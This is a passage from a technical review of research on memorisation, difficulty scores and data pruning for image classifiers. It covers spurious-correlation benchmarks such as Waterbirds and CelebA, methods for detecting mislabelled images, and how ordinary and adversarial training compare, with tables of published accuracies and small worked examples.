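In an invented example with a window of four epochs, a hard image with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.129 and a score of 0.084. An easy image with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.99 scores about 0.0003. A mislabelled image that stays between 0.01 and 0.02 scores about 0.006, because its probability barely changes. EL2N would rank the mislabelled image highest of the three. When Cho and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of CIFAR-100 and pruned a tenth of the images by DUAL score, nearly all the images they removed were mislabelled.

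The table gives their test accuracies (%) for ResNet-18. Networks trained on the full sets reached 95.30% on CIFAR-10 and 78.91% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 30% removed | 50% | 90% | CIFAR-100, 30% removed | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.39 | 93.20 | 83.74 | 75.15 | 71.68 | 45.09 |
| Forgetting | 95.48 | 94.94 | 46.64 | 77.52 | 70.93 | 26.87 |
| EL2N | 95.44 | 95.19 | 38.74 | 77.13 | 68.98 | 8.89 |
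| DUAL | 95.25 | 94.95 | 54.95 | 77.43 | 74.62 | 34.38 |
| DUAL with Beta sampling | 95.51 | 95.23 | 87.09 | 77.86 | 74.66 | 54.54 |

Removing up to half of CIFAR-10's training images changes accuracy little if the easiest are removed first. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, every method loses at least one percentage point of accuracy when 30% are removed. When 90% are removed, using any of the three scores to choose which images to keep gives far lower accuracy than choosing at random, because hardly any typical images remain.

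Cho and colleagues' remedy, Beta sampling, picks images at random, with probabilities that depend on the DUAL score and the network's average confidence, and it favours easier images as the pruned share grows. With 90% of CIFAR-10 pruned, applying the same sampling to EL2N raised its accuracy from 38.74% to 87.00%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of even random selection, which uses no difficulty score, from 45.09% to 51.76%. About 70% of the advantage of Cho and colleagues' method over plain random selection at that pruning level therefore comes from preferring easy images.

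On ImageNet, DUAL with Beta sampling reached 73.3% accuracy with 30% of the training images removed, compared with 73.1% for the full set. With 90% removed, it reached 60.0%, compared with 52.3% for random selection and 12.9% for EL2N.

Pruning is meant to save time, but scoring the images takes time too. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared methods under time budgets that included scoring, using the best subset size and number of epochs for each method. Across eight budgets each for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a simple approach did best in all 16 cases: a random subset balanced by class, a new random subset every epoch, or the whole training set for fewer epochs. When time was ignored, selecting images by forgetting scores often gave the highest accuracy if at least half the data was kept, but at those sizes the choice of method made little difference.

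Liu and Han did not test DUAL, a score that takes less compute than most because it needs only 30 epochs of training on CIFAR. Cho and colleagues report that using it to remove half the images in CIFAR-10 cut total time by 35.5% with no loss of accuracy. But they compared this with a full run of 200 epochs, and a shorter run on all the images might have saved as much time.

### How memorised exceptions can preserve a shortcut

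The best evidence for the argument about exceptions comes from datasets with a spurious feature, one that correlates with a label in the training set but is unrelated to the label's meaning. The standard example is Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images of birds on land or water backgrounds. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A network can therefore classify 95% of the training set correctly using only the background.

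The remaining 240 or so images are atypical because a network that relies on backgrounds would misclassify them if it had not trained on them. They are also the only images in the set that provide evidence against relying on the background. Researchers measure success by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study the problem in a simplified setting. Each input has three parts:

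$$x=(x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon).$$

The core feature $x_y$, like the bird, depends only on the label $y$. The spurious feature $x_a$ depends on an attribute $a$, such as the background, and the factor $\gamma$ makes it stronger and so faster to learn. The last part, $\epsilon$, is random noise specific to each example, like the irrelevant details of a photograph. In the illustration, $a$ agrees with $y$ in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples, and $\gamma$ is 5.

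Without the noise, the model learns the spurious feature first and classifies the majority correctly. Its loss on the minority is still high, and it can reduce that loss only by moving its boundary towards the core feature, so it ends up classifying new examples of both groups correctly. With the noise, the model can memorise each minority example by its own details. The loss then falls to zero while the boundary is still based on the spurious feature.

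A calculation with invented numbers shows why training favours memorising. There are 100 training images. The background agrees with the label in 90 of them and disagrees in the other 10. The core feature has size 1, the background has size 5, and each image has noise of size 20 in a direction of its own. Suppose that training finds the smallest weights that give every image a margin of 1. Without noise, these weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the background, with a squared length of 1, because any weight on the background would lower the margin of one of the two groups.

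With noise, the smallest weights are about 0.10 on the core feature and 0.12 on the background, plus a small amount on each image's noise. Their squared length is only 0.10. The background adds 0.62 to the margin of images that agree with it and subtracts 0.62 for exceptions. The ten training exceptions still reach a margin of 1 because their memorised noise adds about 1.52. A new exception has different noise, so its margin is $0.10-0.62=-0.52$ and the classifier gets it wrong.

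Bayat and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a linear classifier, in the limit of a very large training set and weak weight decay. Training accuracy approaches 100% with or without noise. Accuracy on test examples also approaches 100% if the noise vanishes, but otherwise the classifier's prediction matches the spurious attribute with a probability approaching one. Because that attribute agrees with the label in only half of test examples, test accuracy is then no better than guessing.

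The second result needs two conditions. The noise must have many more dimensions than $\log n$, so that different examples' noise is nearly at right angles, and the spurious feature must be strong enough:

$$\gamma\gg\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m},$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the size of the noise in each of its $d$ dimensions and $m$ is the number of majority examples. Photographs plausibly meet the first condition, since each has many details of its own. Whether they meet the second depends on the shortcut. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, so for deep networks the evidence has to come from experiments.

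### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues' method raises the loss on images that a network gets wrong when it has not trained on them. They first train two networks on random halves of the training set, so that every image has a prediction from a network that never saw it. They then train a new network $f$ with the loss

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_i)+\log \bar p^{\,\mathrm{ho}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big),\,y_i\Big).$$

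Softmax is the function that turns class scores into probabilities. The term $\bar p^{\,\mathrm{ho}}$ contains the held-out class probabilities, corrected for how often each held-out answer occurs with each recorded label. The shift applies only during training.

With two classes, the shift multiplies the network's odds by the held-out odds. Suppose the network gives each label a probability of 0.5 for two images of waterbirds, one on water and one on land. For the bird on water, the held-out probability of "waterbird" is 0.9, so the combined probability is also 0.9 and the loss is 0.11. For the bird on land, the held-out probability is 0.1, so the combined probability is also 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. The push from each image is one minus the combined probability, so it is nine times as large for the bird on land. To bring that bird's combined probability to 0.9, the network's own odds must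 reach 81 to 1.

The background also becomes less useful to the network, because the held-out predictions already contain most of the information the background gives about the label. The network could reduce most of the remaining loss by using features of the bird.

Just Train Twice, a simpler method from 2021, trains one network, collects the training images it misclassifies, and gives them more weight when training a second network. If the first network fit every training image, there would be no mistakes to collect, so the method uses heavy weight decay or early stopping to prevent this. Identifying mistakes from held-out predictions avoids the problem.

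Bayat and colleagues compare the methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The table gives accuracies in percent. In the lower rows, the researchers used group labels for the validation images to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
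|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 83.5 | 66.4 | 95.4 | 54.3 |
| Memorisation-aware training | None | 90.4 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary training | Validation | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Memorisation-aware training | Validation | 90.4 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

The gains in the worst group are too large to attribute to chance, but they do not depend much on the particular loss. The held-out mistakes seem to matter more than how a method uses them. Another method uses the same kind of mistakes to divide the images into groups, then trains for the worst group. Without group labels, it also reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and came within a point on CelebA, at 89.1%.

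Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores for the Waterbirds images. After ordinary training, the estimates were higher for birds on the wrong background. After memorisation-aware training, they were lower overall and similar across groups. This fits the theory, but the drop in memorisation may not have caused the gain. A network that recognises birds can classify a waterbird on land correctly by learning from the other waterbirds, so that image's memorisation score would fall in any case.

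These methods work because the exceptions share features with the majority. A waterbird on land has the same kind of beak and feet as the thousand or more waterbirds on water. An ostrich among garden birds has much less in common with the rest of its class, so a higher loss mostly makes the network memorise it sooner. The recommendations conflict for the apple-like plate. Held-out networks would probably classify it as an apple, so memorisation-aware training would raise its loss, while Xu and colleagues' Benign Adversarial Training would lower its weight for the same reason.

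### Good, bad and ugly memorisation

Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation is often harmless. They illustrate this with a regression task in which a model predicts a number from one useful feature and many example-specific ones. The targets contain random errors, and the models train until they fit the targets almost perfectly. Only the size $\sigma_\epsilon$ of the example-specific features varies.

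- **Good** ($\sigma_\epsilon=10^{-4}$). The model learns the true curve and uses the example-specific features only to fit the leftover errors. Its predictions have a sharp spike at each training point, but new inputs close by lie on the true curve.
- **Bad** ($\sigma_\epsilon=10^{-3}$). The example-specific features are now strong enough to explain much of the target. The model fits the training set with them and learns only part of the true curve. The Waterbirds problem is of this kind.
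- **Ugly** ($\sigma_\epsilon=0$). The model has nothing but the useful feature, so it can fit the errors only by bending the curve itself through every wrong point. Predictions between those points become very poor, and early stopping generally prevents this.

Training proceeds the same way whether giving hard images more weight helps or hurts, and training accuracy cannot show which is happening. Only accuracy on held-out data can, which is the reason to build held-out predictions into the loss.

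### Removing hard images to break a shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim (2025) reach nearly the opposite recommendation in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They drew a coloured line down the middle of 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class (2% of that class) and added the same line to every test image of another class. When the training images were the easiest in their class, the network misclassified almost none of the altered test images as that class, but when the training images were the hardest, it misclassified almost all of them.

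The network learned to use the line on easy images during the first epochs but later stopped relying on it. An easy image has clear features that lower its loss, so the line soon adds nothing. On a hard image, the line may be the clearest evidence for the label, and the network keeps using it.

A test on CelebA photographs supports the same conclusion. Mulchandani and Kim trained networks to classify gender from a set in which half of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of those men, starting with the easiest, did not help. *Better than Balancing* had also found that removing the examples that contribute most to a shortcut can make a classifier stop relying on it.

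The conflict with Bayat and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two groups of researchers mean different kinds of hard images. A waterbird on land is hard to classify because the image lacks the shortcut, and giving it more weight makes the shortcut less useful. But when an image of a man with glasses is hard because his face is blurred, extra weight makes the network rely on the glasses. An ordinary difficulty score does not distinguish between these cases.

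*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* analyses why. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ the share of images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In a simplified model of a wide network, if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

then early in training every majority image has an expected loss below $\log 2$, the loss of an even guess between two classes, and every minority image has one above it. How clearly the bird itself is visible makes no difference to this division. For $\alpha=0.95$, the background has to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. EL2N and other scores based on loss would then mostly rank the images by background.

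Mulchandani and Kim's method has the same problem. If the shortcut is weak, images that contain it are spread evenly over the difficulty ranking, and removing the hardest images of each class removes the harmful ones along with others. This worked on CelebA, where they didn't need to know who wore glasses. If the shortcut is strong, as on Waterbirds, images that contain it look easy, and the hardest images are mostly the minority that the network needs. For Waterbirds they therefore used group labels and removed only hard images whose background matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%.

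Keeping the hardest images is not a safe alternative. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five scores and several ways of selecting examples on ten datasets with known spurious features, two of them text datasets. Favouring difficult examples sometimes weakened the link between the label and the spurious feature in the selected subset, but networks trained on such subsets did not reliably do better on the worst-performing group. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) also warn in *DROP* that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

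The de-biasing method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations* scores the two sources of difficulty separately. It first trains a network to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight to the images with the lowest loss. It then adds the logarithm of that network's probabilities to a second network's output scores, much as memorisation-aware training does, so that the second network has to learn the core feature. Each network's loss over training gives one difficulty score. Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen using both difficulty scores, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. This supports giving some hard images more weight, provided the score measures the right kind of difficulty.

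### The cost on typical images

Up-weighting exceptions usually lowers accuracy on the majority. On CelebA, memorisation-aware training reduced average accuracy from 95.4% to 92.3%, which raised the number of errors by about two thirds. Accuracy on the formerly worst group rose by more than 35 points, so accuracy on the rest of the test set fell by more than 3.1 points. Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy by 7.6 points on CelebA and 4 on Waterbirds.

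The Waterbirds average seems to be an exception, since it rose from 83.5% to 90.4% with memorisation-aware training. The likely explanation is that researchers calculate this average in different ways. Suppose an ordinary network gets 99% of the majority and 68% of the minority right. Its average is 83.5% if the two groups count equally, but 97.5% if they count 95 to 5, as in the training set. These figures are very close to the two averages for ordinary training in the table. A second network that gets 92% and 89% right has a higher average than the first if the groups count equally (90.5%), but a lower one with the training proportions (91.9%).

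Mulchandani and Kim weight their averages by the training proportions, and average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 92.5% with their method. Part of the drop may come from having a smaller training set, since they also removed images to balance the two classes. Even so, 92.5% is below the 95% that a classifier would score on the same mixture by using only the background. When new images follow the training set's pattern, a shortcut such as the background is useful evidence, and a network that stops using it makes more mistakes on typical images.

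## Rare images and wrong labels: when removal helps in ordinary training

Removing atypical images from a training set discards both mislabeled images, which harm the classifier, and rare, correctly labeled images, which it needs according to the long-tail theory. The effect on accuracy depends on the proportion of each.

Jiang and colleagues removed the SVHN images with the lowest C-scores and trained networks on the rest. Accuracy rose at first, then fell once they had removed about 10,000 images, roughly 14% of the standard training set. They attribute the pattern to mislabeled images having the lowest C-scores, followed by rare but correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing images at random.

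In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts a CIFAR-10 test label as wrong if the roughly 50 people who classified the image most often chose another class. By that standard, 0.8% of the test labels are wrong. The same rate in the training set would mean about 400 wrong labels among 50,000.

### How many wrong labels make removal worthwhile

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, gave random labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-100 training images. A network trained on the full set had a test error of 50.4%. Training without the randomly labeled images lowered the error to 35.5%, a reduction of roughly 1.7 percentage points per 1,000 wrong labels removed.

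Removing correctly labelled images lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the images. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, accuracy fell by about 0.25 points for every 1,000 images removed at random and by about 2.5 points for every 1,000 high-influence images removed. If the correct images lost are as useful as average ones, removal leaves accuracy unchanged when about 13% of the removed images are mislabelled. If they are as useful as the high-influence ones, about 60% must be mislabelled. These percentages combine results from different networks and assume that effects add up, so they are only a guide.

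Guo's results for ImageNet show that wrong labels make up most of the selected images only when the cut-off is strict. Guo used validation images that people had relabelled, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. A single ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers misclassified, 61% had wrong labels. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named a class that was present.

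The number of wrong labels in the dataset matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by how quickly the model learned them, using cumulative accuracy or cumulative confidence as a substitute for the C-score. More than 95% of the images in the lowest-ranked quarter had corrupted labels.

That success rate would not carry over to the original dataset. If a cut-off catches 95% of 12,500 wrong labels, and 5% of the images it selects are correctly labelled, then it also selects about 1.7% of the 37,500 correctly labelled images. The same cut-off applied to 400 wrong labels and 49,600 correct ones would select about 380 wrong labels and 830 correct ones, so about 31% of the selected images would be mislabelled. This helps explain why removal had no clear benefit on CIFAR-10.

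### Leaving out the highest EL2N scores

Paul and colleagues left about 500 images out of their best 40% subset of CIFAR-10, which is close to the estimated 400 wrong labels. But they describe the highest-scoring images as a mixture of wrong labels, unusual members of a class, odd backgrounds and odd angles. Leaving these images out mattered less when the subset was larger, probably in part because 500 images would be 2.5% of a 20,000-image subset but only 1% of the full set.

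Paul and colleagues advise caution about excluding high-scoring images without a validation set, because some may be the only examples of a useful subpopulation. They also found that EL2N did not correlate with memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, so their result is not evidence for removing the most memorised images.

When many labels are wrong, keeping the highest-scoring images gives much lower accuracy than keeping a random subset. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) corrupted 10% of CIFAR-10's labels and kept the quarter of the images with the highest EL2N scores. Test accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter. If all 5,000 wrong labels end up among the 12,500 images kept, 40% of the new training set is mislabelled.

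Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, gave wrong labels to 30% of the training images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset. Accuracy collapsed when they removed images with the lowest EL2N or forgetting scores first, as is usual in data pruning, but initially rose when they removed images with the highest scores first. They compared both orders with an ideal ranking that removes every mislabelled image first and then correctly labelled images at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing images with the highest EL2N scores first did about as well as the ideal ranking.

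This ranking is ideal only for finding wrong labels, since it doesn't account for which correct images are most useful to keep. Matching it is good evidence that EL2N finds randomly assigned wrong labels, but weak evidence that it keeps rare images. Freese and Theunissen also found that images ranked among the hardest under their true labels tended to rank as easier under false ones, so a wrong label may be harder to detect on an unusual image than on a typical one. They caution that artificial noise may make such results look too good.

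Without added noise, reversing the order had little effect on accuracy at moderate levels of pruning. Freese and Theunissen attribute this to redundancy, because an image that adds little to a large training set can become important once similar images are gone.

### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues measure how strongly gradients from other images counteract an image's recorded label. When a photo of a bird is labelled "dog", its own gradient raises its score for "dog", but gradients from correctly labelled birds raise its score for "bird". A classifier learns a correctly labelled dog of an uncommon breed slowly, but gradients from other images should counteract that label less.

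The margin at epoch $t$ is the network's score for the recorded class minus its highest score for any other class, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average over $T$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k^{(t)}(x)\Big).$$

Pleiss and colleagues stop measuring at the first reduction in step size, before the network memorises most wrong labels.

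To choose a cut-off, the method adds a fake class and moves a random $1/(c+1)$ of the training images into it, where $c$ is the number of real classes. The network can fit these images only by memorising them, so their AUMs show what values to expect from mislabelled images in that dataset. The method then removes any image outside the fake class whose AUM is at or below the fake class's 99th percentile. A second run puts different images in the fake class, so that those used in the first run can be checked. The two partial runs together take about as long as training one network normally.

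The table shows results on datasets without artificial noise. WebVision50 and Clothing100K contain web images whose labels nobody has checked carefully.

| Dataset | Images removed | Test error, full set | Test error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
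| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Removing CIFAR-100 images at random always raised the error, so the gain there came from which images were removed. This is good evidence that removal can help in ordinary training even on a fairly clean dataset. It is less clear that the removed images were mislabelled, as Pleiss and colleagues suppose, because many CIFAR-100 images are ambiguous. In their tests with 20% random labels, AUM gave a slightly lower error on CIFAR-100 than removing exactly the corrupted images did (34.5% against 35.5%), so it must also have removed other images that did harm.

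Pleiss and colleagues attribute the small number of images removed from ImageNet to careful annotation. The 11.1% error rate that Guo reports for the validation labels casts doubt on this explanation. If the training labels have a similar error rate, AUM missed most of the errors, perhaps because people often confuse the same pairs of classes.

AUM has trouble with such systematic errors. Suppose that 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset are labelled "dog", and that the network has so far learned only how often birds get each label. With one image in eleven moved to the fake class, it gives a bird a probability of about 0.55 for "bird", 0.36 for "dog" and 0.09 for the fake class. The margin is the logarithm of the assigned label's probability divided by the highest probability among the other labels. It is about −0.4 for a bird labelled "dog" and −1.8 for a bird in the fake class, so the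 mislabelled birds are above the cut-off and stay in the training set. If their labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, their margin would be about −2.6 and the method would remove them.

Pleiss and colleagues found this failure in practice. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were systematically wrong, AUM lowered the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while removing exactly the mislabelled images lowered it to 10.8%. With 20% wrong, AUM still worked well, with an error of 10.3%. Real mistakes are often systematic to some degree. For example, a car is more likely to be mislabelled as a truck than as a dog (*Dissecting Sample Hardness*, 2024).

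### Forgetting during training on a second set

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the training set in half, train a network on the first half until it fits every image, and then continue training on the second half alone to see when the network forgets images from the first. The second-split forgetting time of an image in the first half is the epoch of this second stage after which the network never again classifies it correctly.

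If a cat in the first half is labelled "dog", the network soon goes back to predicting "cat" when it trains on thousands of correctly labelled cats and dogs in the second half. If the first half contains the only ostrich, few images in the second half resemble it, so training on them does little to change the network's prediction for it. Maini and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model, which forgets mislabelled images first and rare ones only after much longer training.

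They tested detection by mislabelling 10% of the images. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Cumulative accuracy | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Cumulative confidence | 0.947 | 0.860 |
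| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Cumulative confidence is slightly better than Maini and colleagues' score on CIFAR-10, and cumulative accuracy is better on CIFAR-100, although they write that their score outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. The advantage of the second split is more in which correctly labeled images it keeps. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, removing the images learned last lowered accuracy more than removing images at random, while removing the images forgotten first lowered it less. With noisy labels, removing the images forgotten first raised accuracy.

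The test on rare images used CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, each made up of five classes ranging in size from 32 to 500 images. Learning time depended strongly on class size, but forgetting time hardly did. However, even the smallest class had about 16 images in each half of the training data, so the network could keep learning about that class from the second half. This would not be possible for a subpopulation with only one image.

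The score also flags some correct labels as wrong. In a network trained to distinguish horses from airplanes, the images forgotten earliest included horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. The network had relied on the background, so removing these images would strengthen that shortcut, as with waterbirds on land.

The result depends on the step size used for the second half. With a very small step size the network forgets nothing, and with a very large one it can forget everything. When the step size was similar to that of the first half, scores from different random starts had a correlation of 0.81.

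### Augmentation and disagreement between networks

Augmentation trains a network on randomly altered copies of each image, such as mirror images and crops. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) reasoned that extra copies should help a network learn a rare image but not a wrong label. In one version of their test, they treated the 20% of CIFAR images with the lowest C-scores as atypical and shuffled the labels of another 20%.

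D'souza and colleagues ranked the images by the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. Without augmentation, the atypical and mislabelled images overlapped more and more in the ranking and could not be separated by the end of training. With augmentation, the atypical images rose in the ranking while most of the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom, although these began to rise late in training as the network memorised them. Separation was best when the researchers augmented all the images for three epochs and then only the fifth with the lowest probabilities.

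Better separation did not always improve accuracy. In this version of the test, switching from standard augmentation to augmenting only the uncertain images raised accuracy from 77.0% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 60.4% to 56.4% on CIFAR-100.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that uncertainty alone could not distinguish a hard medical image from a mislabelled one. It helped to also check whether the network's prediction matched the label, because predictions for mislabelled images mostly differed from their labels throughout training, while predictions for hard images matched part of the time.

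Horváth and colleagues instead train three networks briefly, rank the training images by loss in each, and scale the ranks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). An image with average rank $\bar\rho$ gets the score $\bar\rho(1-\bar\rho)$, and they keep the images with the highest scores. An average rank of 0.5 gives 0.25, while 0.97 and 0.03 both give about 0.03, so the method discards images that are consistently very hard or very easy. Keeping a quarter of the images this way beat random selection by 3.8 to 11.3 points in every test with corrupted CIFAR labels. But a rare, correctly labelled image that has a high loss in every network also gets a low score, so the method discards such images along with mislabelled ones.

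### What extra information can reveal

According to Feldman, when a subpopulation has only one training image, a learner cannot distinguish a useful image from a useless one. Usynin and colleagues extend this to mislabelled images, saying they are statistically indistinguishable from useful rare ones during training. That claim is too broad, because Feldman excludes wrong labels in subpopulations with many other images, and the detection results confirm that most of these errors can be detected from learning dynamics.

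Most of the detection tests cover only that easier case, because researchers put wrong labels on randomly chosen images, most of which were typical. But Feldman expects that in most benchmark datasets only relatively atypical images are mislabelled. If the only ostrich in a training set is labelled "airplane", learning dynamics can reveal the error only as far as the network recognises features the ostrich shares with other birds.

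More data can show which subpopulations recur. In the earlier simplified case, 3,679 of the 5,679 single images were useful. A second set of 20,000 images would contain another member of about 63% of the useful subpopulations, identifying about 2,326 of the single images as useful. Of the 3,353 still without a match, about 40% would be useful, compared with 65% of the original group. Memorising the unmatched images would therefore be less worthwhile, but the data still would not show which of them were useful.

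Relabelling brings in knowledge from outside the dataset. A person who has seen ostriches elsewhere can correct the label, so the image stays in the training set as a useful example. But people disagree about labels. The two relabellings of ImageNet that Guo used agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. A correct label also doesn't show how often similar images will appear, which is the central question in Feldman's argument.

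## Ordinary and adversarial training compared

When Xu and colleagues trained image classifiers adversarially, atypical images lowered accuracy on typical ones. This is a reason to down-weight atypical images in classifiers that must resist attacks, but it applies to most image classifiers only if the same thing happens in ordinary training.

### Typical accuracy in ordinary training

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues repeat the experiment with ordinary training. They trained a smaller and a larger network on the typical images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, adding none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. Adding atypical images did not lower accuracy on typical images for any dataset, whereas in adversarial training that accuracy fell on all three. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, it was slightly higher when all the atypical images were included.

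In ordinary training, the distance between the internal representations of different classes grew until the last epoch. In adversarial training on CIFAR-100, it grew at first but began to shrink around epoch 100, when the network started fitting many more atypical images. However, at any given epoch, ordinary networks trained with more atypical images also had smaller distances between classes. This did not lower their accuracy on typical images, so a smaller distance between classes does not by itself explain the harm in adversarial training.

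The choice of test images makes harm hard to detect in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues kept only test images that ordinary networks trained on the full dataset classified correctly at least 80% of the time. If memorising an apple-like plate had made those networks misclassify an apple, that apple would probably not have counted as typical. This favours the networks trained on the full dataset and may explain the slight gain on CIFAR-100.

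Other results suggest that atypical examples can also hurt ordinary training. Pleiss and colleagues lowered the error on CIFAR-100 by removing 13% of the training images. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 hard and 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, then dropped the hard ones halfway through. Test accuracy rose in both ordinary and adversarial training, but it rose more in adversarial training, where they measured it under attack. Because they chose hard images for half of the training set, the gain in ordinary training would probably be smaller on a normal dataset.

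### How an attack can make a harmless image harmful

A toy example shows why the kind of training could matter. It is an invented illustration and reports no published result. A linear classifier separates apples from plates using two features. The apple feature is 1 for typical apples and −1 for typical plates. One odd plate also has an apple feature of 1, but it has a private feature of 0.5, perhaps a scratch that appears in no other photograph. The private feature is zero for every other image. The classifier answers "apple" when

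$$a\,x_{\text{apple}}-p\,x_{\text{private}}>0,$$

where $a$ and $p$ are positive weights.

Ordinary training can fit the odd plate by making $p$ more than twice $a$. A typical apple has no private feature, so its margin stays $a$ however large $p$ becomes.

Suppose an attack can shift each feature by up to 0.1. In the worst case, the odd plate has an apple feature of 1.1 and a private feature of 0.4, so fitting it requires $0.4p\ge1.1a$, or $p\ge2.75a$. The attack can also add 0.1 of the private feature to a typical apple, so the apple's worst-case margin is $0.9a-0.1p$. This margin falls from $0.9a$ without the odd plate to about $0.63a$ with it.

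| Largest shift | Smallest private weight that fits the odd plate | Apple's worst-case margin without the odd plate | With the odd plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| 0.05 | $2.33a$ | $0.95a$ | $0.83a$ |
| 0.1 | $2.75a$ | $0.9a$ | $0.63a$ |
| 0.2 | $4a$ | $0.8a$ | 0 |

If the shift reaches 0.5, the attack can erase the private feature and make the odd plate identical to a typical apple. No classifier can then fit the attacked plate without misclassifying apples.

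For smaller shifts, the example explains a loss of adversarial accuracy but not of clean accuracy, because an unaltered apple keeps its margin of $a$. Clean accuracy could also fall if some apples had a little of the private feature. The classifier would start to mistake an apple for a plate at a private feature of 0.5 when $p=2a$, and at about 0.36 when $p=2.75a$.

### Training on only the easiest or hardest images

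Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compared ordinary and adversarial training directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. They ranked the images' difficulty by average loss over a training run. Each kind of training had its own ranking, based on the loss on attacked images for adversarial training.

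The experiments used ordinary training and adversarial training with either PGD or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM changes every pixel once, by the full amount allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. It is a weaker attack than PGD, and training on it does not make a network truly resistant.

With PGD training, the network trained on random images lost adversarial accuracy late in training, while the one trained on the easiest images did not. On the test set, the adversarial accuracy of the network trained on the hardest images never rose clearly above 10%, the level of random guessing, and changing the optimiser or the step size did not help. With ordinary or FGSM training, the hardest images still produced a useful classifier, and the gap between networks trained on easy and hard images was much smaller.

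Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment at several attack sizes, choosing the images that networks misclassified most or least often during training. The table shows percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Attack size in training | Clean, easiest 10,000 | Clean, hardest 10,000 | Adversarial, easiest 10,000 | Adversarial, hardest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 78.46 | 77.60 | – | – |
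| 2/255 | 75.66 | 45.47 | 62.00 | 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 | 32.17 | 51.51 | 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 | 19.92 | 39.56 | 8.68 |

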